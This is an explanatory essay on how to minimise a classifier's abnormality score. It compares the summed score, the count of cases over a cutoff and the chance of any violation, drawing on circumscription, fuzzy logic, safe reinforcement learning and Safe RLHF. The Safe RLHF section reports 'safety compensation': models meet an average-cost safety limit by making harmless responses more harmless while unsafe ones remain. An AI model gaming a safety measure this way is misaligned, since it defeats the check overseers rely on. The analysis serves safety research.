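# Three ways to minimise a learned abnormality score: total score, number of cases over a cutoff, and chance of any violation

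## Minimising a predicate when the predicate is a learned score

An instruction such as "act so that as little as possible is abnormal" has an exact meaning in logic, where each thing is either abnormal or not. That meaning comes from circumscription, a method the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced in *Circumscription* (1980). It lets a reasoner use rules that have exceptions without first listing the exceptions. Logicians still work on it, and Xie, Wang and colleagues report in *Minimal reduct for propositional circumscription* that it is widely used in model-based diagnosis, the search for faulty parts that would explain why a system malfunctions.

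A present-day AI system would more likely get its notion of abnormality from a classifier, a program trained on examples to give each thing it examines a score between 0 and 1. When abnormality is a score instead of a yes or no, the instruction to keep it to "as little as possible" no longer determines which option to choose. Somebody has to decide what the phrase means, and the logic helps less with that decision than one might expect.

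### Birds fly unless abnormal

McCarthy's starting point was that ordinary rules need endless qualifications. A rowboat will get you across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if none of them is broken, if they fit each other, and anyone can go on adding conditions. "Birds fly" has the same trouble with penguins and ostriches. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote such rules with an escape clause, a predicate for abnormality. Simplified a little, and with Ab for the predicate, the rule about birds is:

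bird(x) and not Ab(x) → flies(x)

(His own axioms apply the predicate to an aspect of the bird, so that a bird with abnormal flying can still have normal feathers.)

The rule alone does not prove that a particular bird flies, because that bird might be abnormal. Circumscription adds a preference among models, where a model is one complete way things could be, consistent with every stated fact. *Know your exceptions* (2024), a paper on how formal systems represent exceptions, uses two birds, Tweety and Chilly. Chilly does not fly, so Chilly is abnormal in every model. Tweety is abnormal in some models and normal in others. A model in which only Chilly is abnormal ranks as more normal than one in which both birds are. The reasoner keeps the most normal models, and Tweety flies in all of them. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, that conclusion no longer follows.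 Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new facts can remove old conclusions.

*The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic* (Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter, 2009) requires the set of abnormal things to be minimal with respect to set inclusion. One model is more normal than another if everything abnormal in it is also abnormal in the other, and the other has at least one further abnormality. Whoever writes the axioms must also say which other predicates may differ between the two models. Tweety flies in one model and stays on the ground in the other, so they can be compared only if "flies" may vary. McCarthy's 1980 definition held all other predicates fixed, while the 1984 version lets chosen ones vary.

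### Inclusion does not count

In the 1980 paper, McCarthy first explains a minimal model as one where "as few as possible" things satisfy the predicate, which sounds like a count. The formal definition that follows uses set inclusion instead, which can give a different result. Suppose the facts are that either bird a cannot fly, or birds b and c both cannot. One minimal model then has the abnormal set {a} and another has {b, c}. Neither set contains the other, so inclusion does not rank them, even though {b, c} is twice the size of {a}. The reasoner keeps both models and concludes only what holds in both, namely that either a is abnormal or b and c are. In McCarthy's own, simpler example, A is a block or B is a block, and circumscription lets us conclude only that either A is the only block or B is.

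Minimising the number of abnormal things would select {a}. Alviano (2017), in *Model enumeration in propositional circumscription via unsatisfiable core analysis*, explains that circumscription in its simplest form selects the models that are minimal by inclusion, while finding the models with the fewest abnormal things is a different computational problem, MaxSAT. *Note about cardinality-based circumscription* (Moinard, 2000) is devoted to the counting version.

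For finite sets, ranking by count never contradicts ranking by inclusion, since a proper subset always has fewer members. But counting also ranks pairs of sets where neither contains the other, which requires assuming that every abnormality has the same weight. The facts don't supply that assumption, and an engineer deciding whether one cracked turbine blade or two blown fuses explains a fault may well reject it.

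Counting abnormalities does not always break the tie either. In an example from the 1984 paper, objects do not fly unless they are abnormal in one aspect, canaries fly unless they are abnormal in another, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety is an abnormal object if he flies and an abnormal canary if he does not, so the count is one either way. The common-sense answer is that he flies, and McCarthy gets it by ranking the two aspects so that the reasoner prefers an abnormal object to an abnormal canary. McCarthy admits that he has no general prescription for stating such priorities.

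### An abnormality function

Three years later, McCarthy outlined a more general scheme in *Yet another approach to circumscription* (5 August 1987), an unpublished working note of a few dozen lines that is only a sketch. He proposes choosing the models that minimise an "abnormality function", which maps models to some ordered domain. Ordinary circumscription is the special case in which the function returns the set of abnormal things and these sets are ordered by inclusion.

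In the note, McCarthy suggests describing birds with a string of true-or-false entries, one for each possible oddity (a bird that does not fly, an ostrich that does). He compares the strings entry by entry, and one ranks below another only if none of its entries is higher. This is equivalent to ordering sets by inclusion. If the digits stand for a, b and c, the set {a} becomes 100 and {b, c} becomes 011, and neither ranks below the other.

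McCarthy then credits a remark to "Vladimir", presumably Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician whom the 1984 paper names as an advocate of defining circumscription through orderings. If the entries are read as the binary digits of a number, every pair becomes comparable. The string 100 is four and 011 is three, so {b, c} is now smaller than {a}, the opposite of what a count gives. If a is the last digit instead of the first, the strings are 001 and 110, or one and six, and {a} is smaller. Each digit outweighs all the digits to its right combined, so choosing the order of the digits sets a strict order of priority.

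The note also shows how to get the same effect with two entries p and q by replacing them with the triple "p and q", "p", "p or q". The four combinations of p and q become 000, 001, 011 and 111, which the entry-by-entry comparison already ranks completely, with p mattering more than q.

Inclusion, counting and binary digits all fit the scheme, but they treat {a} and {b, c} differently. A real-valued function would fit too. The note contains no probabilities or weighing of evidence, so it gives no guidance on which real-valued function to use.

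### What the number means

McCarthy gave two reasons for leaving numbers out. In 1980 he argued that someone who hears a puzzle about crossing a river in a boat thinks of the normal situation before considering bridges or sea monsters, let alone their probabilities. In 1984 he added that ordinary probabilities would be "fine if we had the numbers". A trained classifier produces numbers, so the lack of them is no longer an objection.

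A plan is a course of action being evaluated. It involves one or more cases, which are the steps, objects or outputs the predicate applies to. A violation is a case that really is abnormal, whatever score the classifier gave it. For example, if a system pays a company's invoices, a plan is one way of settling the month's bills, each payment is a case, and a violation is a payment that breaks the company's rules.

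A classifier's score of 0.3 for a payment could be the probability that the payment breaks the rules, where a payment either breaks them or does not. It could also be the degree to which the payment is odd, which can be intermediate even when nothing about the payment is uncertain. Dubois, Lang and Prade (1989), in *Automated reasoning using possibilistic logic*, insist on this distinction between uncertainty from incomplete knowledge and intermediate truth from vague predicates. Their example is the rule that the younger a person is, the more certain it is that he or she is single. "Young" is a matter of degree, but a person is either single or not, even if we are unsure which.

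Degrees of truth and probabilities follow different rules. In the fuzzy logic that Dubois and colleagues describe for vague statements, "p or q" is as true as the truer of its parts, and the truth of "not p" is one minus the truth of p. If a payment is odd to degree 0.5, then "it is odd or it is not odd" is true only to degree 0.5, whereas in probability theory that statement always has probability 1.

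Whether the score is a degree or a probability matters most when the goal is to minimise the probability that a plan contains any violation. That goal needs an event that either happens or does not. Suppose there are three payments, each with a score of 0.3. If the scores are degrees of oddness, "some payment is odd" is true to degree 0.3 in fuzzy logic. All three payments are slightly odd, so there is no uncertain event to assign a probability to. If the scores are probabilities, the chance of at least one violation is between 0.3, when the payments only go wrong together, and 0.9, when no two ever go wrong together. A designer with a graded predicate can still define a yes-or-no event, for instance by calling a payment a violation when it is odd to degree 0.7 or more. But the original score does not give the probability that a payment will reach that cutoff.

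Dubois and colleagues also use numbers in a more modest way. They give the assumption "this bird is not an abnormal bird" a certainty of 0.8, and "this bird is not an abnormal Antarctic bird" a certainty of 0.9, where Antarctic birds normally do not fly. When Tweety turns out to live in Antarctica, the assumptions conflict, and the reasoner keeps the more certain one and concludes that Tweety does not fly. Weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would have led to the same conclusion if the larger weight stayed on the Antarctic assumption. Only the order of the weights matters because the reasoner never adds them, so it makes no difference whether 0.8 represents twice as much as 0.4.

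Once a planner adds scores or treats them as chances, their size matters, so they need to be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases it scores p, a share p are violations. For example, about 200 of a thousand payments with a score of 0.2 should break the rules. This definition makes sense only for scores that are probabilities of a crisp predicate. It also depends on the population of cases, so a classifier calibrated on one company's invoices may not be calibrated on another's. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can fail to distinguish violations from other cases. If 2 per cent of all payments are violations, a classifier that scores every payment 0.02 is perfectly calibrated. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration.

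### Plans that nothing beats everywhere

Set inclusion does have a direct counterpart for scores. Write a set as a list of zeros and ones, and "is a subset of" becomes "is no higher at any position". Let the entries be any numbers between 0 and 1 and the comparison still works. A plan is pointwise-minimal if no available alternative scores at most as high on every case and lower on at least one. (The term is easy to confuse with the pointwise circumscription of Lifschitz (1986), in *Pointwise Circumscription*, which replaces the single minimality condition by many local ones, each about changing the predicate from true to false at one point.)

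In that definition, "available" plans must be limited to those that get the invoices paid. Two plans may involve different cases, and the natural convention is that a case absent from a plan scores 0. Under that convention, a plan that pays nobody would beat every other plan. In the logic, facts and fixed predicates guard against this problem, but they can be too loose. The 1984 paper shows that if "bird", "penguin", "ostrich" and "canary" may all vary, minimisation eliminates abnormality by eliminating all birds. Bonatti and colleagues find that whales likewise disappear from the preferred models unless some fact requires one to exist.

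Pointwise comparison uses only the order of the classifier's scores, so any monotone rescaling (a change to all scores that keeps their order) leaves the result unchanged. The scores therefore don't need to be calibrated, and the comparison works with either meaning of a score.

Comparing two plans case by case rarely ranks one above the other. A plan with scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and a plan with 0.05, 0.20 and 0.31 are incomparable because the second scores 0.01 higher on the last payment. If two plans' scores were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one plan was lower in every case would be 1 in 4 with three cases and 1 in 512 with ten. Real plans are more alike than that, but longer plans still give more chances for a reversal. A crisp predicate makes more plans comparable because most cases are plainly normal under both plans and agree at zero, while learned scores seldom agree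 exactly.

Picking a pointwise-minimal plan at random would be a poor solution. Suppose the choice is between a plan with scores 0.99 and 0.01 and a plan with scores 0.02 and 0.02. Both are pointwise-minimal, so the random pick could be the first plan, which has a near-certain violation and is pointwise-minimal only because its second score is 0.01 lower.

In logic, unranked alternatives do little harm. A reasoner left with {a} and {b, c} can believe "one or the other" and wait for more facts. A planner cannot carry out "one or the other". It has to execute a single plan, so it needs a rule that says how much worse on one case is worth how much better on another. There are at least three candidates:

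- Minimise the summed score, the total of the scores over all the plan's cases.
- Minimise the above-cutoff count, the number of cases that score at or above some chosen cutoff.
- Minimise the any-violation probability, the chance that the plan contains at least one violation.

The three objectives can rank sets differently even when every score is 0 or 1 and correct. The summed score and the number of cases over the cutoff then both equal the number of violations, so minimising either one favours {a} over {b, c}. The probability of any violation is 1 for both sets, so minimising it favours neither.

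The three measures also relate differently to pointwise comparison. A plan with the lowest total score is always pointwise-minimal, because lowering any one score lowers the total. Counting cases above a cutoff can miss such improvements. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, two payments at 0.4 tie with two payments at 0.1. The chance of any violation can even reverse the pointwise order. If one plan makes two payments to the same doubtful supplier, each with a 0.3 chance of breaking the rules, and they break them together or not at all, the chance of any violation is 0.3. Another plan makes two payments with a 0.25 chance each, and at most one of them can be a violation. This plan scores lower on both payments, but its chance of any violation is 0.5.

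## The three objectives and how they rank the same plans

Suppose a plan has n cases and the classifier gives them the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The summed score is their total:

S = Σ sᵢ

The above-cutoff count, for a cutoff τ, is

C = the number of cases i with sᵢ ≥ τ

and the any-violation probability is

V = P(at least one of the n cases is a violation)

Anyone with the scores can compute S and C. V also depends on whether violations in different cases tend to occur together. If they are independent, so that a violation in one case makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of no violation is the product of the separate chances, and

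V = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that case i is a violation and Π means "multiply over all cases". With calibrated scores, sᵢ can stand in for pᵢ. S is then the expected number of violations, meaning the average number over many repetitions. That holds with or without independence, because expected values always add.

### One example in full

Take three ways of settling a month's bills, each of which pays everyone the company owes. Plan A makes a single payment, with a score of 0.9. Plan B makes three payments at 0.45 each. Plan C makes eleven, one at 0.55 and ten at 0.04. The cutoff is 0.5, the scores are calibrated and violations are independent. (The letter C alone always means the count. The scores are far higher than a real company would accept, which makes the differences easy to see.)

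| Plan | Scores | S | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | one at 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Plan B | three at 0.45 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Plan C | one at 0.55, ten at 0.04 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.70 |

For Plan B, V is 1 − 0.55³, and for Plan C it is 1 − 0.45 × 0.96¹⁰. Minimising S selects Plan A, even though it has the highest chance of a violation. Minimising the count selects Plan B, and minimising V selects Plan C. Comparing the plans case by case does not settle the ranking, because each plan scores higher than each of the others on some case, however we match up the payments.

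The disagreement is easier to follow if we write V as a sum too. Under independence, minimising V means maximising the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). Taking logarithms shows that this is the same as minimising the sum of −ln(1 − pᵢ). All three objectives then add up a penalty for each case, and they differ only in the penalty they assign to a given score.

| Score | Cost under S | Cost under C | Cost under V |
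|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.799 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.303 |

Plan C's riskiest payment scores 0.35 lower than Plan A's only payment, but its ten small payments add 0.40 to the sum, so Plan A has the lower S by 0.05. V depends on the chance that every payment is in order. Raising one payment's score from 0.55 to 0.9 cuts its chance of being in order from 0.45 to 0.10, a fall of more than three quarters. Adding ten payments at 0.04 cuts the chance that the whole month is in order by only a third. Plan C therefore has the lower total under V, at 1.21 against 2.30 for Plan A.

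Plan B ranks first on the count because its three payments all score just under the cutoff, so none is counted. With a cutoff of 0.4, its count would be 3. The same payments add up to 1.35 under S, the highest total of any plan, and to 1.79 under V, which puts Plan B between the other two.

The plans also differ in how many violations they produce. Plan A has exactly one violation 90 per cent of the time and never has more than one. Plan B has none 17 per cent of the time, one 41 per cent and two or three 43 per cent (the figures are rounded). Plan C has none 30 per cent of the time, one 49 per cent and more than one 21 per cent. Minimising S selects Plan A, even though it is the most likely to contain a violation, because it can't contain a second.

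### How far the three can diverge

Write N for the number of violations in a plan, so that V is the chance that N is at least 1. If any one case is a violation, the plan contains a violation, so V is at least as large as the largest pᵢ. In the other direction, N is 0 when there is no violation and at least 1 when there is, so its average cannot be less than V. Since the average of N is Σ pᵢ, and no probability exceeds 1,

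max pᵢ ≤ V ≤ min(1, Σ pᵢ)

The part of this that says V ≤ Σ pᵢ is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. There is also an exact relation between the two quantities. Outcomes without violations contribute nothing to the average of N, so

expected number of violations = V × (expected number, given at least one)

This is 0.90 × 1 for Plan A, 0.83 × 1.62 for Plan B and 0.70 × 1.36 for Plan C. If two plans have the same V, their S can differ only through the last factor, the average number of violations when there is at least one.

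Control engineers use Boole's inequality to replace a limit on V with separate limits on single cases. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), a paper on controllers that plan ahead under uncertainty, gives each constraint its own maximum chance of violation. If these maximums add up to no more than the overall limit, the chance of violating at least one constraint stays within that limit. A company that wanted at most a 1 per cent chance of any irregular payment among ten could allow 0.1 per cent for each, or 0.55 per cent for one difficult payment and 0.05 per cent for each of the other nine.

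*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) gives the corresponding result for an agent that should stay within a safe set of states for T + 1 time steps. If the expected share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. An expected share of δ/(T + 1) unsafe steps is an expected number of δ, so this is V ≤ S in another form. Chen and colleagues point out that the converse is false. For example, suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe at every one of 100 steps and a 99 per cent chance of never being unsafe. Its V is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

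Boole's inequality is therefore safe to use for a limit but can be unreliable for ranking plans. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), which deals with the chance that some voltage in a power grid exceeds its maximum, explains that the sum overstates the chance of any violation because it counts an outcome once for each violation in it. The paper's remedy is to subtract the probability that all the violations happen together, which gives V exactly when there are two cases.

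Under independence we can say how large the gap gets. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of no violation is at most e^(−S), which gives

1 − e^(−S) ≤ V ≤ S

When violations are independent and rare over the whole plan, minimising S and minimising V nearly always lead to the same choice. If S is 0.02, for example, V lies between 0.0198 and 0.02, so a plan with a slightly lower sum could have a higher V only if the two sums were within about 1 per cent of each other. At S = 0.95, V can be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.95, a range wide enough to allow the reversal between Plan A and Plan C. Low scores on single cases don't guarantee a low S, since a thousand payments at 0.001 have a sum of 1.

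The count has a looser connection to the sum. Every case at or above the cutoff adds at least τ to S, so S ≥ τC, or

C ≤ S/τ

A plan with a sum of 0.9 can have at most one case at 0.5 or higher, but a low count does not limit the sum unless we also know the number of cases. A thousand payments that each score 0.49 have a count of 0, an expected 490 violations and, if they are independent, a V of almost exactly 1.

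### When violations are linked

Take twenty payments with a score of 0.05 each. The sum is 1 and the count at a cutoff of 0.5 is 0, whatever the links between the payments. V can be almost anything:

- If all the violations coincide, for instance because every payment relies on one doubtful authorisation, V is 0.05. When something goes wrong, all twenty payments are violations.
- If the violations are independent, V is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, with 1.56 violations on average when there are any.
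- If the violations are mutually exclusive, V is 1. Exactly one payment is always wrong, as it would be if one of twenty invoices were known to be a forgery and nobody knew which.

If the payments are only partly linked, V falls in between. Suppose they go to four unrelated suppliers, five to each, and each supplier's payments are either all in order or all violations. V is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19.

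Links of this kind can reverse how two plans rank on V. A plan with one payment at 0.1 has a tenth of the sum of the twenty-payment plan and, if violations are independent, a much lower V. But if the twenty violations always occur together, the twenty-payment plan has a V of 0.05, half that of the single-payment plan.

The ranking of Plans A, B and C by V also depends on how their violations are linked. Plan A has only one payment, so its V is fixed at 0.90. Without knowing how the violations are linked, we can only place V between 0.45 and 1 for Plan B and between 0.55 and 0.95 for Plan C. If Plan B's violations coincide, Plan B has the lowest V. If the violations within Plans B and C overlap as little as possible, Plan A has the lowest V. If violations are independent, Plan C does. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a planner that minimises V also needs a model of how violations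 are linked, which a classifier that scores cases one at a time does not supply. The independence formula is a common default, but it usually overstates V when violations share causes.

### Which of these plans are pointwise-minimal

A plan with the lowest sum is always pointwise-minimal, since any plan that beat it pointwise would have a lower sum.

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) give the general version in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, which is about automatically designing structures, where lightness competes with rigidity. They call a pointwise-minimal design "efficient". Any design that minimises a weighted sum of the objectives is efficient if all the weights are positive. If some weights are zero, the only guarantee is that no alternative is better on every objective, so one might still be better on some and equal on the rest.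 A designer who gave small payments zero weight could therefore get small payments that are more doubtful than they need to be.

De Weer and colleagues also warn that weighted sums can miss efficient designs. Suppose one plan scores 0.1 and 0.8 on two payments, another scores 0.8 and 0.1, and a third scores 0.48 on both. All three are pointwise-minimal, but no choice of weights gives the even plan the lowest weighted sum. The two lopsided plans average 0.45 on each payment, so at least one of them always has a lower sum. Under independence the even plan has a V of 0.73 and the lopsided plans 0.82, so minimising V selects a plan that no weighting of the raw scores would.

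The sum can still be used to list every pointwise-minimal plan. Alviano describes an algorithm that finds all inclusion-minimal models by repeatedly taking the smallest model that does not contain one already on the list. A similar algorithm for scores goes through the plans in order of increasing sum and keeps each one unless a plan already on the list beats it pointwise. This works because if any plan beats it pointwise, then some pointwise-minimal plan with a lower sum does too, and that plan is already on the list.

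A plan with the lowest count may not be pointwise-minimal, because payments scoring 0.1 and 0.4 both add nothing to the count when the cutoff is 0.5. Breaking ties by the sum fixes this. If plan Q beats plan P pointwise, Q's count is no higher and its sum is lower, so Q ranks above P.

For V the answer depends on the links between violations:

- Under independence, a plan with the lowest V is pointwise-minimal as long as that V is below 1. Lowering any pᵢ then raises the chance of no violation. If every available plan contains a certain violation, V is 1 for all of them, and a planner that looks only at V may choose any.
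- If violations are mutually exclusive in every plan, V equals the sum and the proof for the sum applies.
- If violations always coincide as far as the scores allow, V equals the highest score. A plan with scores of 0.3 and 0.3 ties with one that has 0.3 and 0.1, so a plan with the lowest V may not be pointwise-minimal.
- If the links differ from plan to plan, V can be higher for a plan that scores lower on every case, as in the earlier example of the doubtful supplier.

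Minimising the highest score has one advantage over minimising a sum. With suitable positive weights, a weighted maximum can select any option that no alternative beats on every objective at once, a result included in *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022). One such option is the even plan, which scores 0.48 on both payments and wins with equal weights.

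### "Something is abnormal" in fuzzy logic

If the scores are degrees of oddness, V has no meaning until someone defines a yes-or-no event. Fuzzy logic can still assign a degree to the statement "something in this plan is abnormal", but this doesn't settle which objective to use, because fuzzy logic has several rules for "or" and their results differ in the same way as the objectives' do.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, study such rules as a means of building logical knowledge into the training of neural networks. They start from a rule for "and" and derive "or" from it: "a or b" means "not both not-a and not-b", where the degree of "not a" is 1 − a. If "and" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" takes the maximum. If "and" multiplies, "or" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). In a logic named after Jan Łukasiewicz, "a and b" has the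 degree a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "a or b" then has the degree a + b, capped at 1. Extending each "or" to all the cases in a plan gives three different degrees for "something is abnormal":

| Rule for "or" | Degree of "something is abnormal" | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max sᵢ | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic sum | 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
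| Capped sum | min(1, Σ sᵢ) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |

Minimising the maximum favours Plan B, minimising the probabilistic sum favours Plan C, and minimising the capped sum favours Plan A. The capped sum equals S until S reaches 1 and stays at 1 for any larger S, so a plan with a sum of 1.35 ties with one whose sum is 40.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists all three among the common choices. The usual requirements on "or" don't narrow them down, because all three rules meet them. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes a method for combining logic with neural networks, gives four requirements: combining x with 0 leaves x unchanged, raising either part never lowers the result, and neither the order nor the grouping of the parts matters. The family of rules that van Krieken and colleagues list under the name Yager also meets them. These rules raise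 each score to a power p ≥ 1, add the results, take the p-th root and cap it at 1. With p = 1, the rule is the capped sum and favours Plan A. With p = 2 it favours Plan C, and with p = 6 it favours Plan B.

Fuzzy logic lets a designer choose how to combine the cases, although its usual quantifier could suggest otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains, in the standard versions with quantifiers, "there exists an x such that …" takes the highest degree among its instances (strictly, the supremum), whichever rule the logic uses for "and". "There exists an abnormal payment" is therefore as true as the most abnormal payment is abnormal. This is a convention about the quantifier, and it makes one payment at 0.45 exactly as bad as a thousand payments at 0.45. A designer who objects to that can join the cases with a different "or" and stay within fuzzy logic.

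The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an interpretation of fuzzy degrees that shows the assumption behind the maximum rule. The degree of a statement is the share of voters who accept it. In general these shares behave like probabilities, and the share for "a or b" depends on how far the two groups of voters overlap. If each voter has a fixed level of scepticism, the share for "a or b" is the maximum of the two separate shares. For example, suppose 100 auditors are ranked by strictness. If the 30 strictest object to one payment and the 20 strictest object to another, 30 object to at least one of them. The same arithmetic applies to violations that coincide. The probabilistic sum corresponds to independent violations, and the capped sum to violations that overlap as little as possible. Each fuzzy rule computes V correctly for one pattern of links between violations and wrongly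 for others, because it uses only the separate degrees.

Some logics avoid combining degrees. *Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025) reviews a fuzzy logic in which a valuation assigns degrees to the basic statements, and a model is minimal if no other model lies below it in an ordering of valuations. This is closer to pointwise comparison than to any of the three objectives. Penalty logic, which Marquis describes in *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases*, by contrast assigns a penalty to each formula and adds up the penalties of the formulas that a possible world violates. Formulas that must hold have an infinite penalty.

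Research on soft constraints, which a solution can satisfy to varying degrees, leaves the choice of rule to the modeller. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) uses a general framework in which the modeller supplies one operation for combining values and another for comparing them. Here, the constraint is "this payment is normal", and each payment satisfies it to degree 1 − sᵢ. The fuzzy version of the framework rates a plan by its worst-satisfied constraint and selects Plan B. The probabilistic version multiplies the degrees and selects Plan C. The weighted version gives each constraint a penalty, here sᵢ, and selects Plan A, which has the lowest total.

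## The case for minimising the summed score

Suppose that every payment that breaks the rules costs the company £1,000 to put right, however many others go wrong in the same month. If the scores are calibrated, each plan's expected cost is £1,000 times its summed score, which is £900 for Plan A, £950 for Plan C and £1,350 for Plan B. In general, if each violation does harm h, a plan's expected harm is h × S, so the plan with the lowest sum does the least harm on average.

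The expected number of violations does not depend on how the violations are correlated, so a planner can rank plans by expected harm using only the separate scores.

Over a thousand months, Plan A produces about 900 bad payments and Plan C about 950. Plan A is the most likely to contain a violation, and Plan C has about 200 more clean months. But if the company pays for each violation, those clean months don't make up for Plan C's extra bad payments.

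When violations do different amounts of harm, the expected harm is the weighted sum Σ hᵢsᵢ, where hᵢ is the harm from a violation in case i and sᵢ is that case's score. Because this sum is an amount of harm, a planner can compare it with other costs. If a violation loses £1,000, a £20 check that lowers a payment's score from 0.05 to 0.02 saves £30 on average, so it is worth making. The argument assumes that the harm from one violation does not depend on whether there are others.

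If the scores measure how odd each payment is, their sum measures the plan's total severity. Two payments scoring 0.2 then count the same as one scoring 0.4, which is reasonable only if a score of 0.4 is twice as bad as a score of 0.2.

### Planning one step at a time

A planner doesn't have to compare whole plans to find the lowest sum. It can work backwards from the end with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by first solving the shorter problems inside it. For each situation the planner might reach,

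lowest remaining sum = the minimum, over available actions, of (score of this step + expected lowest remaining sum afterwards)

Scores from earlier steps don't appear in the formula because they add the same amount to the total for every way of continuing. V can't be split into a sum over steps like this, because once a violation has occurred, V is 1 whatever follows. The best way to continue can therefore depend on whether a violation has already occurred, so the planner has to keep track of that.

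The same property makes sums convenient in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count a limit on expected total cost among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. They say it is popular because it has the same form as the reward. A learner can treat "reward minus λ times cost" as a single reward, where λ is the weight given to cost, and use ordinary algorithms. They describe problems that limit the chance of ever entering an unsafe state as much harder to solve directly, and most of the work they review relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

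Their formulation includes a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the cost of each successive step. With a factor of 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. The expected-harm argument supports this discounting only if later violations do less harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots and other systems that must stay safe while they learn. It uses an undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed number of steps, with no cost below zero.

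### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that score well on a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced this single score with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model learned from the safety labels and the harmlessness rankings. Its output is positive for responses it classes as harmful and negative for those it classes as harmless.

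Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful model whose every response has a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they limited the average instead:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost + d ≤ 0

where d is an adjustable margin. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the model on reward minus λ times cost, and the other raises λ if the average cost is over the limit or lowers it if the average is under. In the terms used so far, the plan is the model's whole way of responding and each response is a case. With a fixed set of prompts, the average cost ranks models exactly as the sum does.

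Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. Researchers still build on this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while a finished model is generating text, leaving the model unchanged.

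### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identify a weakness they call "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two responses with harmfulness scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit on the average, but the second response is unsafe. A larger safety margin doesn't rule this out, because the model can meet it by lowering the scores of responses that are already harmless.

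This example is a stronger objection to Safe RLHF's cost measure than to expected harm. The cost is roughly a log-odds, so 1/(1 + e^(−cost)) is the modelled probability that the response is harmful. A cost of −10 corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 and a cost of +5 to 0.993. These probabilities add up to about one harmful response out of the two, so the harmless response does not cancel the harmful one. Moving a harmless response from −5 to −10 lowers its probability of harm by less than 0.7 percentage points, yet it lowers the total cost by 5, enough to offset a response that is almost certainly harmful. The expected-harm argument supports adding probabilities but not adding log-odds.

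Compensation also occurs in training. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B under the expected-cost limit, about a third of the 128 samples in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training, compared with only a few under their own method. The gap was smaller on test prompts, where 9 per cent of responses from the published Safe RLHF model were unsafe, compared with 4 per cent from theirs. On the smaller Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but 23 per cent of its responses were unsafe, compared with 9 per cent under their method.

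These percentages come from the same cost model that guided the training, so they could make either method look safer than it is. GPT-4o, judging mostly different prompts, also rated more of their responses safe, with 72 per cent against 51 for Alpaca-7B and 69 against 46 for Llama3.2-3B. The two Llama runs differed in learning rate as well as constraint, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

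They fix this by replacing each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. The two responses in the example then contribute 0 and 5, so the −10 no longer offsets the 5. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if every response has a cost of zero or less (ignoring responses with zero probability). This restores the requirement that Dai and colleagues had given up. In each batch, the algorithm trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and adds a penalty for unsafe ones. The penalty weight λ can rise up to a cap but never fall.

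Rectifying the scores stops negative ones from cancelling positive ones, but the new objective is still a sum of scores and doesn't measure expected harm. Whenever the total stays above zero, some unsafe responses can be traded for others. Six responses at +0.5 have a lower total than one at +5, but each has a modelled probability of harm of 0.62, which gives 3.7 expected harmful responses instead of about one. A response at −0.1 adds nothing to the total, although its modelled probability of harm is 0.48.

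### Scores that can't go below zero

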